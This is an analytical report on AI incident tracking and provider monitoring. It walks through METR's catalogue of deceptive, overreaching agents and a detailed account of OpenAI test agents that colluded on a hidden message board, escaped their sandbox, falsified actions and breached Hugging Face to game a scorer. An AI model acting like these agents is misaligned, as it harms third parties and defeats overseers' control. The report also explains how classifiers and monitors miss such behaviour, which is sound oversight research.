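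The totals are probably too high because OpenAI measured its failure rates on "challenging" conversations, and the calculation applies them to all conversations of this kind. The direction of the change is more reliable than its size, if OpenAI measured every model the same way.

Relying on the databases alone would have led to a very different conclusion. A search of the OECD's monitor found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories, only one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. In the AI Incident Database, the estimated number of harms rose from 2 in 2024 to at least 10,014 in 2025, almost entirely because two of the 2025 entries described a problem affecting large numbers of people.

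Incident rates are easier to calculate for self-driving cars, because American regulators require crash reports and the industry publishes estimates of miles driven. Reported crashes that caused injury or property damage rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. Estimated mileage more than tripled, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4.

The method is less useful for a new danger. A constant bias cancels out, but reporting often increases after a widely publicised case. If the reporting rate rises from 5% to 10% while the true number of harms stays the same, the count doubles. The researchers couldn't classify AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms or deepfake scams, partly because attackers don't publish how often they try. Their software doesn't estimate a trend from a database if either period has fewer than three matching incidents, which will usually be the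 case for a new danger. They acknowledge that the method won't identify new ways AI causes harm.

### Borrowing from public health

Health officials often have to act before they know how many people are ill. Abraham and colleagues adapt one of their solutions, which is to decide what phase an outbreak has reached instead of waiting for an exact rate. They propose six phases for a type of AI incident:

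1. No recorded occurrence
2. Rare occurrence
3. Rapid expansion without effective controls
4. Endemic (common and persistent) and uncontrolled
5. Endemic but controlled
6. Rare and controlled

Each phase suggests a response, from watching for early signs to mandatory reporting and audits.

The researchers used data on self-driving cars to check whether news reports reveal the right phase. Companies that test such cars in California must report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. The researchers compared this record with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.12, and allowing for late news stories barely improved it. The database had no incidents in more than half of the months, although California had at least one collision every month. When the researchers applied the same rules to both records,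 the phases matched 15% of the time, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

The AI Incident Database includes some incidents outside California, so a perfect match was impossible, but that can't explain all the empty months. The number of incidents in the database was flat between December 2020 and November 2024, while the rate per mile driven appeared to fall, though the fall wasn't statistically significant.

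The researchers learned more by reading the database's entries, which showed Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, the arrival of its rival Cruise in 2022, and the crash that led Cruise to stop in 2023. They conclude that a panel of experts could judge the phase from such clues. But the researchers already knew the outcome, and a real panel would not. They also concede that the clues show where companies were driving, not whether the cars had become more dangerous.

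Nobody counts how many people make deepfakes, so there is no equivalent of miles driven. The researchers instead used the number of stars (a kind of bookmark) that programmers had given to eight deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub, with less weight for older stars. They also used Google searches for "deepfake" to adjust for public attention. The adjusted series, based on 296 recorded deepfake incidents, shows a lasting rise from March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged.

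A year's lead time would be very valuable, but the researchers found the break using data through September 2025, and someone with data only up to March 2022 might not have seen it. GitHub stars also don't count people who use a simple app without visiting GitHub. The break still appeared when several of the model's settings were changed, but those checks can't show whether stars track use.

The final label was also partly a matter of judgement. The six-phase rules classified deepfakes as endemic but controlled. The researchers instead called them uncontrolled because they knew of no measure that had reduced the risk overall. Uber suspended its self-driving tests immediately after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, but no one can withdraw a deepfake tool that thousands of people have already copied.

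### Can AI models sort the reports?

Entries are becoming too numerous for people to classify by hand. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts and eight language models each classified the same ten incidents. The experts then agreed on a final answer for each incident. For categories with a natural order, the researchers scored agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

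The models did worst on the risk levels defined in the EU's AI Act. Four of the eight, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored below zero, meaning they agreed with the experts less than chance would predict. Several models matched or outperformed the experts on the severity of harm, its cause and the broad type of risk.

Matching the experts on severity isn't a high standard, because the two experts' agreement with each other scored only 0.31. Severity is the most important label for early warning if a few events cause most of the damage. The comparison may also make the models look better than they are, because their scores measure agreement with the experts' joint answer, which should contain fewer mistakes than the experts' initial separate answers.

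The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.6 study the models' errors and suggest clearer instructions. With these instructions, Opus 4.6 equalled or beat the experts in every category. But it was tested on the same ten incidents that had prompted the new instructions, so the result is little evidence of how well it would classify others. MIT plans a larger test that includes incidents not used to revise the instructions.

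### A list of behaviours

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists cases in which an agent knowingly acted against its users' intentions, whether or not harm resulted. It had 44 cases by June 2026. METR scores each case for how far the agent went beyond what it was supposed to do (overreach) and for what it did to avoid being caught (deception). In 25 cases, the agent showed at least some overreach and some deception. In five, it took steps that might have fooled the user even on closer inspection.

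*Scheming in the wild* (2026) argues that incident databases built on news reports favour stories with a human victim and measurable harm, so they tend to miss technical misbehaviour that hurts nobody. The paper proposes searching public sources for such misbehaviour directly.

News stories also rarely explain why a system failed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) mentions a chatbot that insulted minorities, where the only recorded cause was "distributional bias". An engineer can learn little from that label about what to fix, and can't tell from it whether the incident shares a cause with anything worse. METR has full transcripts for the 18 cases from its own tests, but companies' public accounts of other cases often contain very little detail.

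METR's scores depend on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The highest scores go to agents that resist an active investigation or an attempt to shut them down. The NRC similarly rates a near miss by the safeguards that remained, although METR doesn't calculate a probability and uses a language model to assign the exact scores.

For loss of control, this kind of list is a better warning than a count of harms. It was part of the evidence behind a risk assessment that METR published in May 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the assessment's conclusion that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR expected more robust versions to become substantially more plausible within months. It didn't predict the attack on Hugging Face that July, but readers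 of the list already knew that agents sometimes broke out of their test environments.

As a count, the list is even less informative than the AI Incident Database. METR found more than 100 cases of successful cheating in its own tests and included only those it thought most interesting. Another 21 of the 44 cases come from Anthropic's reports on its own models, compared with three from OpenAI, so a company could look safer by publishing less. The list also deliberately excludes misuse, such as a model helping a terrorist, because the model is doing what its user wants.

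None of the 44 agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence in its logs, but an agent that did so successfully might never appear on the list. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld much more serious cases. In October 2026 it warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. If that continues, the list could become misleading.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* still gave the total as 44. According to the article, METR wants AI companies to track such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. If the companies also published how many tasks their agents had attempted, outsiders could begin to tell whether a longer list of incidents meant that the agents were worse or just that more of them were in use.

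## How AI providers monitor use, and what they have caught

Providers' logs contain failed attempts at misuse that never reach a public database, but the providers have to find them among millions of ordinary messages a day.

### Filters and false alarms

The automated filters, called classifiers, can block an answer before the user sees it. If the model is working as an agent, its commands need checking as well. Wrongly blocking an answer harms a user much less than wrongly banning them or reporting them to the police, because they lose only one answer and can ask again.

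Suppose a service has ten million users and one of them is dangerous. Its detector flags a dangerous user 99% of the time and a harmless user 0.1% of the time. On average, it would raise 0.99 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones (9,999,999 × 0.001), so a flagged user has only about a 1 in 10,100 chance of being the dangerous one. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to be about 10,000 times lower.

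Five investigators spending an hour on each alarm would need a year to review them all. But a second automated check examines only the flagged users, so it can be slower and more thorough. If it clears 99% of the harmless users and keeps 95% of the dangerous ones, about 100 false alarms remain, which one investigator could review in less than three weeks. The dangerous user still has a 94% chance of being referred to that investigator. The gain depends on the two checks making different mistakes. If the same innocent topics trigger both, and the second check clears only 80% of the harmless users, 2,000 false alarms remain.

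Detection is harder in real services because the detector gets many chances to be wrong about each person. If every harmless conversation has a 0.1% chance of setting off an alarm and each user has 50 conversations a year, the detector will flag nearly half a million of the ten million users at least once. Sidhu and colleagues warn that catching incidents without overloading the people who check the alerts may become harder as AI systems grow.

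### Clio and the search for patterns

Classifiers screen for misuse that somebody has already defined. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to find misuse that nobody has defined yet. The system takes a large sample of conversations and uses a language model to write a short description of each, such as the task the user wanted done. It converts each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers, and groups the similar ones. A model then gives each group a title and a summary, and sorts the groups into broader categories that an analyst can browse.

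The researchers tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew. It put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a provider can afford to repeat it often.

Several steps protect privacy. The model has instructions to leave personal details out of the descriptions and summaries, Clio discards groups that come from only a few accounts, and another model deletes any summary that still contains private information. When the researchers checked the results from 5,000 real conversations, they found no private data in the final summaries.

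These protections apply in full only when Anthropic studies how people use Claude in general. For safety investigations, it switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check. It can also trace the results to individual accounts, because it needs to identify an account to ban it. Only a small number of authorised staff may see those results.

Anthropic's best catches with Clio were networks of accounts working together. In one network, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke a rule, but together they showed a coordinated spam operation, and Anthropic removed the accounts. Anthropic also ran Clio after the October 2024 launch of a model that could operate a desktop computer, because it knew it hadn't foreseen every risk.

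Clio also revealed weaknesses in Anthropic's classifiers. They wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, ordinary programming questions related to security, and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They also flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group devoted to unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. The classifiers for weapons may well do better, but the 99% in the example above is generous. The researchers used another model to judge whether flags were correct, and that model could also be wrong.

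Clio is much less useful against a single dangerous person. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it finds only patterns across many conversations and could miss one case of extreme misuse. It is therefore better suited to risks that grow with adoption than to risks that arise once a threshold is crossed.

Later work has developed the idea and tested its privacy. OpenAI's 2026 audit of 700,000 samples of ChatGPT traffic also looked for problems nobody had listed, but in the model's behaviour rather than the users'. *CanaryBench* (2026) stress-tests summaries of grouped conversations for leaked private details, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how someone might extract private information from Clio's output. If such leaks prove serious, providers will find it harder to justify sharing even summaries with outsiders.

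### Investigation, bans and sharing

Anthropic's staff read the relevant conversations before making the final decision about a suspicious group, and the company doesn't ban anyone automatically based on Clio's results. Some investigations begin with other sources, which Anthropic says include tips from intelligence partners and publicly available information.

A person whose account is banned can open another. OpenAI wrote about a Russian influence operation called "Stop News" in October 2024. A year later it was banning the operation's accounts again, as it reported in *Operation “Stop News”* (2025).

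AI companies could make it harder for a banned user to move to another service by sharing what they learn. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about flaws in models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities. Six companies have taken part: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In November 2025, it was unclear how the companies were using the agreement, according to Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). The following May, Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) credited the agreement with concrete safety improvements but gave no examples.

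The Forum wants companies to share near misses and precursors voluntarily, with mandatory reports to government reserved for more serious events. It argues that a broad duty to report would overwhelm officials with trivial cases and discourage companies from speaking openly. Aviation's experience supports the second point. But airline pilots send their reports to NASA, whereas the Forum's members mainly inform one another, and the Forum is still exploring how to share with governments. Officials might therefore never learn of the events that would give them the earliest warning.

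### What monitoring has caught

Most of the cases below come from Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The two influence campaigns come from OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, 2026.

| Operation | Provider and date | Scale | Stage when the provider acted |
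|---|---|---|---|
| "ScopeCreep" malware | OpenAI, reported June 2025 | One malicious code repository | Early, before it had spread widely |
| AI-run espionage | Anthropic, detected September 2025 | About 30 targets | Attackers had breached a few |
| Fake dating apps | Anthropic, found April 2026 | At least 25,000 people in two weeks | In full operation |
| Bird flu research | Anthropic, found May 2026 | One researcher, thousands of messages | Early planning |
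| Russian hacking of governments and arms makers | Anthropic, reported September 2026 | More than 20 targets | Hackers had stolen mailboxes and identity records |
| Guided weapons in Yemen | Anthropic, reported September 2026 | Three weapons programmes | One rocket test, apparently a failure |
| Russian front organisation | OpenAI, reported October 2026 | Several Latin American countries | False stories had reached news outlets |
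| False Iranian bylines | OpenAI, reported October 2026 | Seven personas, nearly 100 articles | Articles already published |

In five of the eight cases, the operation had harmed or deceived people before the company caught it. The companies choose which cases to publish, so this isn't an estimate of how often monitoring comes too late. But it shows that monitoring can catch an operation without giving early warning.

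The espionage campaign did harm and also served as a warning. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the company noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it investigated the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them and notified some of the affected organisations. Anthropic concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, and people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign.

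The detection came too late for the organisations already breached, but it gave everyone else a useful warning that an AI system could carry out most of an attack by itself. Anthropic told the public on November 13, 2025. By September 2026 it had seen the same method among every class of attacker it investigated, from state agencies to lone individuals. Other potential victims therefore had at most ten months' public notice before the method spread this widely.

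Changes in what attackers use AI for may be more informative than the number of bans. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that attackers had shifted towards using AI in the later and more complex stages of their operations. An increase in users alone wouldn't cause such a shift. But Anthropic included only accounts with enough detail to analyse, and these may not be typical.

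The influence campaigns that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 were harms already under way. The Russian operators ran a supposed research centre whose Latin American staff apparently didn't know who they were working for. One of the operators' claims concerned a fake email from May 2026, five months before OpenAI announced the bans. OpenAI rated the operation Category 5, higher than any operation it had previously disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

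*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reported that the Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, and that much of the centre's published research appeared to be its employees' own work. Losing their accounts may therefore have only inconvenienced them. OpenAI's main achievement was probably revealing who was behind the centre. The operators' reports boasted of their successes, including a response from a member of the European Parliament, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

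The weapons case in Yemen was closer to a warning. The group used Claude to write guidance software, and Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all. When the rocket test failed, the group returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic found no evidence that the group had put a working weapon into service. But by the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built simulation software that it could run without Claude.

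### The biological cases

Anthropic disclosed five biological cases in September 2026. It didn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and all the work could also have served medicine or public health. The cases are therefore better evidence of interest in using AI for dangerous research than of a planned attack.

The first began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to study changes that could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. The work was planned for a military research institute, which is partly why Anthropic investigated even though the classifier had blocked every related exchange. Investigators found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts and informed governments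 and the other AI companies affected. The operator returned within days, and the research continued.

This case came close to meeting all the conditions for an early warning. The classifier detected a precursor, people understood why it mattered, and they acted before anyone was harmed, although they could only slow the operator down.

The bird flu researcher used Claude for several weeks to plan experiments on how the virus adapts to mammals. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block such work, so the researcher had to use two of its weakest models, which helped mainly with data analysis and planning. Anthropic judged that the researcher benefited only slightly.

 

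The classifiers did little to stop the work in the other three cases. In one, a customer of a reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The proposed research was on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, and the classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. The last two cases concerned toxins and venoms that could lead to painkillers or poisons. Anthropic had designed its classifiers mainly to keep novices away from known biological weapons, not to judge experts' work on new compounds.

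Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It concluded that classifiers can't reliably detect an expert's intent, and that providers should offer the most advanced biological capabilities only to users whose identity and institution they have checked.

### Use that no provider sees

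All these cases involved models running on a provider's computers. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't see what people do with private copies. Users can also remove the model's built-in refusals, in some cases within minutes, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*.

Tech Policy Press reports that Andrew Yoon, director of research at the non-profit CivAI, asked a downloadable Chinese model without its safeguards how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. The answer may not have been usable, but a company hosting the model could at least have investigated the request.

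In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) summarise a memo they wrote for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University. They point to a June 2026 demonstration in which researchers at the University of Toronto used downloadable models to power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. They consider this more worrying than the attack on Hugging Face. In a real outbreak, no AI company would have logs to search. The memo therefore recommends collecting incident reports from everyone who supplies or deploys a model, not just its developer.

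Matias and Zhang also argue that rules based on computing power can't account for agents, whose danger depends on their autonomy, their tools and where people use them. Even when an agent relies on a hosted model, the provider may see only part of what the agent does. Some business customers have agreements under which the provider keeps no record of their conversations, and the platform in the chikungunya case used a service with this arrangement.

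Attackers can also divide their work among several models. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversations and other providers' models for images and suggested replies. In another of Anthropic's cases, a Chinese military researcher used Claude alongside a model on a private network. Sharing information between providers helps with cases like the studio's but not the researcher's. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) likewise describes attackers who use different models at different points in their work.

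AI companies run their most capable models internally for weeks before releasing them, according to Delaney's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*. Customer monitoring doesn't cover this period. Companies can monitor internal use too, but only if they choose to. The Hugging Face attack came from an internal test that OpenAI ran with insufficient safeguards.

### What companies have promised to monitor

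Sidhu and colleagues surveyed the published safety policies of 11 AI developers in July 2026. Seven explicitly described monitoring users. Six described monitoring what their models produce, and the other five mentioned this only vaguely. Eight offered rewards to people who report flaws, but only four clearly described a way for employees to raise concerns. Only two, Microsoft and NVIDIA, had measures for tracing a model's output or behaviour after it reached other companies' products.

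The survey covers companies' written policies, which can differ from what they do. Anthropic got no credit for monitoring users, although it has published some of the most detailed accounts of doing so. A company could also get credit for monitoring that it promises but carries out badly.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found in the group would have scored 54%. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, because their policies concentrated on dangers they had already named, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

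## The Hugging Face intrusion and the signals that preceded it

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and OpenAI took nine days to find out. This happened even though OpenAI had security staff on call and automated monitors on much of its internal work.

### The intrusion

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the test in an environment it had tried to seal off from the internet. It also switched off several safeguards that apply to its customers' agents, to measure the models' full ability.

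METR estimates that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that it had trained the internal model to persist at its work and collaborate with other agents, and never intended to release the model.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible, and 198 of them had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI had meant the agents to work alone, but those that got stuck looked for other ways to pass and found that they could leave messages for one another on an internal service that supplied them with software.

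Investigators from METR and Redwood Research counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board between July 8 and July 13. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but took part anyway. OpenAI also found a few agents that refused.

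The first public account, published by OpenAI (2026) on July 21, was partly wrong about the motive. It described models that were "hyperfocused" on finding a solution to the test. METR later found that the agents had worked out how to produce the flags within hours of setting up the board. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they expected it to reject a flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so the agents could have passed with the flags they already had.

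Between July 11 and July 13, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the models and datasets that the public uses.

### Signals and lead times

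The table measures each signal against 04:38 UTC on July 11, when Hugging Face's production servers first gave the agents confidential data.

| Date | Signal | Who knew at the time | Time before or after the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves the first message, asking others for a missing file | Apparently nobody | 59 days before |
| Around May 26 | Agents reach the internet, and staff see an agent using the message board | One internal team | About 45 days before |
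| June 27 | A security tool flags suspicious network activity | On-call staff | About 2 weeks before |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders find that agents had taken control of the shared service | Incident responders | 5 days before |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again | Apparently nobody | 3 days before |
| July 10 | Agents find working credentials for Hugging Face | Apparently nobody | 19 hours before |
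| July 16 | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an unidentified AI system | The public | 5 days after |
| July 19 | A security tool flags unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI's security team | 8 days after |

The observation in late May was the most valuable of these signals. It offered the longest lead time of those that staff noticed, and it came when OpenAI could still have changed how the internal model was trained. OpenAI was training the model in May and June with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. When OpenAI later reviewed the records, it found that attempts to probe systems outside the task and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had both become more common during one of the training runs. By July, the model had already learned this behaviour, and OpenAI could only try to contain it. OpenAI has not named the team or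 explained what it did with its observation.

The June 27 alert came a day after agents had gained administrator control of the shared service. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the service as a message board. The on-call staff then advised that nobody needed to stop the run. OpenAI hasn't explained why, but an unauthorised hack is hard to recognise during a hacking test because the agents are supposed to be attacking something. The activity continued for another week, until it overloaded the service late on July 4.

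OpenAI responded much more strongly to the outage. On July 5, it took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It then rebuilt the service, blocked the route the agents had used to gain control and reported the flaw to the software's maker. The rebuild also wiped the message board. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7. Early on July 8, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service had come online, agents reached the internet through a different weakness, and they had a new message board the same day.

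Hugging Face uses language models to sort through security data, and this system detected the intrusion by connecting several signals. The company could then reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events, but it couldn't tell whose model was responsible. Commercial models refused to analyse the attack data because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company used a downloadable model on its own computers.

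On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. The alert two days later concerned a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems, and at first nobody linked it to Hugging Face. On July 20, OpenAI's investigators made the connection when they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials because of the intrusion. Neither company could have identified the attacker so quickly alone, because each held only part of the evidence. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that OpenAI's agents had also left traces outside the company in June, when they were posting messages on a German wiki.

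### Where the warning failed

Staff noticed at least three precursors before the breach. The warning still failed because nobody with the authority to keep the tests switched off understood what the precursors implied.

One team at OpenAI had seen message-board activity in May, and the responders on June 27 had seen it too. Yet OpenAI states that neither the board's existence nor its significance was apparent to the leaders in charge of the response on July 5 and 6. The information did not spread within the company, much as news of United's near miss at Dulles had not reached TWA.

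Those leaders therefore treated the outage as a security problem, just as the supplier's support desk in the water-plant example replaced the sensor. Closing one route was useful, but the agents had shown that they would search for routes, share what they found and carry on for weeks, so one more flaw in the rebuilt service would be enough for them to get through again.

OpenAI had time to act. Five days would be too short to secure a complex computer system against such agents, but leaving the test off would have taken no time. By resuming it on July 7, OpenAI lost most of the remaining lead time.

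Hindsight makes the early signals look easier to recognize than they were, as it does with the stuck valve at Davis-Besse. The responders didn't know an attack on another company was coming, and they presumably had other alerts to deal with. OpenAI has been slightly inconsistent about how much they should have seen. In its technical report, it concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the summary it published the same day, August 26, it wrote "should have".

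OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company had handled a similar signal better by suspending staff access to another long-running model. OpenAI could therefore stop a model because of its behaviour, but it had no dependable procedure to ensure that it did.

### What the investigators could examine

On July 29, nine days after it had linked its agents to the attack, OpenAI agreed to let METR and Redwood Research investigate. METR thinks this set an excellent precedent. But three people had only six days on OpenAI's premises to study about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long.

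The investigators gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. METR warns that it made errors, often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about and could have misled the investigators without their noticing. They couldn't run the internal model. On their first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI provided a much fuller set for the third visit. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, quote Greenblatt as saying that this greatly changed the investigators' understanding of the agents' aims.

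OpenAI also limited the period under investigation to June 26 through July 13, and nearly all the transcripts came from July 7 or later. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, although METR states that the removals didn't matter to its conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. METR acknowledges that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in influenced some of its drafting decisions.

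The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its internal investigation, which is the most serious gap for early warning. The outsiders could establish what the agents did in July, but not why staff failed to act on what they saw in May and June. The only account of those decisions comes from OpenAI. Jackson and Ford object that OpenAI chose both the investigators and the evidence while its own interests were at stake. Forlini (2026) adds in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI left out the exact instructions it gave the agents.

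### Would the usual safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI argues that the safeguards in its products would have detected the incident. Its filters for dangerous hacking would have flagged the agents' work as unsafe, and METR thinks they would likely have blocked many of the actions, though it didn't investigate the question. But ExploitGym requires hacking, so the same filters would also have flagged agents that were doing what they were supposed to do. OpenAI turned the filters off for this reason. If a filter flags nearly everything in a test, its alarms can't show that some agents have broken out.

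OpenAI's standard instructions for models may help more. After the incident, the company measured how often its models attacked systems outside their task during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. But METR reports that OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, and the attack needed only a few to start. One agent set up the main message board and one found the Hugging Face credentials. If the number of attackers had fallen from 700 to 7, those seven might still have caused a smaller intrusion.

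The strongest evidence is for having a second model review an agent's riskier actions before they run. In preliminary experiments, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record OpenAI tested. Unlike a general filter for hacking, it could in principle distinguish an attack on the test software from one on a real company.

It would still need an accurate record of the agent's actions. OpenAI states that none of the agents' attempts to falsify their actions affected the logs its monitors use, but METR found falsified actions in some of the transcripts OpenAI had supplied. Both statements can be true only if the monitors use a different record or OpenAI's review missed these cases.

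None of these safeguards was running during the test. OpenAI's evidence is therefore fairly reassuring about its customers' agents but much less so about internal use, where the company's most capable models often work with fewer protections.

OpenAI also had monitors reading models' written reasoning in many of its training runs and most of its internal coding, but not in these tests. OpenAI states that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be right, but OpenAI improved its monitors for the investigation using what it had learned from this incident, so their success on the same incident is weak evidence that they would catch a different one. Staff had also already had much more than a day's notice, and an extra alert would have helped only if people had responded to it differently.

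### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped the tests too late to protect its own systems. The alert came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, and by 14:43 agents had read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. Responders started shutting down the runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. Finding every copy of the models responsible took longer. Staff reported on July 23 that they had shut down all work involving the internal model's family, but on July 29 they found another version still running.

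OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes new rules to shorten this delay. The company's monitors are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A 30-minute limit on July 19 would have stopped the runs at about 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets.

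The rule might have mattered even more on June 27, when the on-call staff apparently needed a reason to stop the run. Under the new rule, they would have needed proof that nothing was wrong, which they couldn't have had because the alert was genuine. This assumes that OpenAI would have classed the alert among the most serious, which is uncertain.

OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. The company is also writing down which kinds of misbehaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. These last changes are the most relevant to what went wrong between May and July.

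On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that this was the first time the company had paused any development for safety reasons.

The Hugging Face incident was only part of the reason for OpenAI's pause. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It had also concluded from a capability test that Astra, an unreleased model that played no part in the attack, might be good enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in OpenAI's safety policy. The policy already committed the company to pausing at that level.

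Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the pause a positive sign and a possible model for handling later concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios cautioned that there was no guarantee OpenAI would give itself enough time, and noted that several senior safety staff had recently left.

### Was it a warning shot?

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. People who work on AI safety use the term for an event that reveals a serious danger while doing limited harm. Much of the incident fits that description. No human directed the agents, and they could probably have done far more damage with the access they gained if they had been looking for something other than information about a scorer.

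The evidence for the intrusion doesn't depend on OpenAI's word. Hugging Face announced it before anyone knew whose agents were behind it, and the METR and Redwood investigators read the agents' reasoning themselves. Some outsiders suspected that OpenAI was advertising its models' abilities. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, called the company's first statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. OpenAI did have an interest in appearing to have very powerful models.

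Experts who spoke to Scientific American were more measured about the incident. One said that the hacking methods weren't wholly new, and that the agents stood out for exploiting several weaknesses in combination and persisting. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, accepted the word "rogue" to describe behaviour far outside what OpenAI had intended, but not to suggest that the model had malicious goals of its own. The incident is therefore much better evidence about agents that break rules to finish a task than about agents that hide their intentions until they can succeed.

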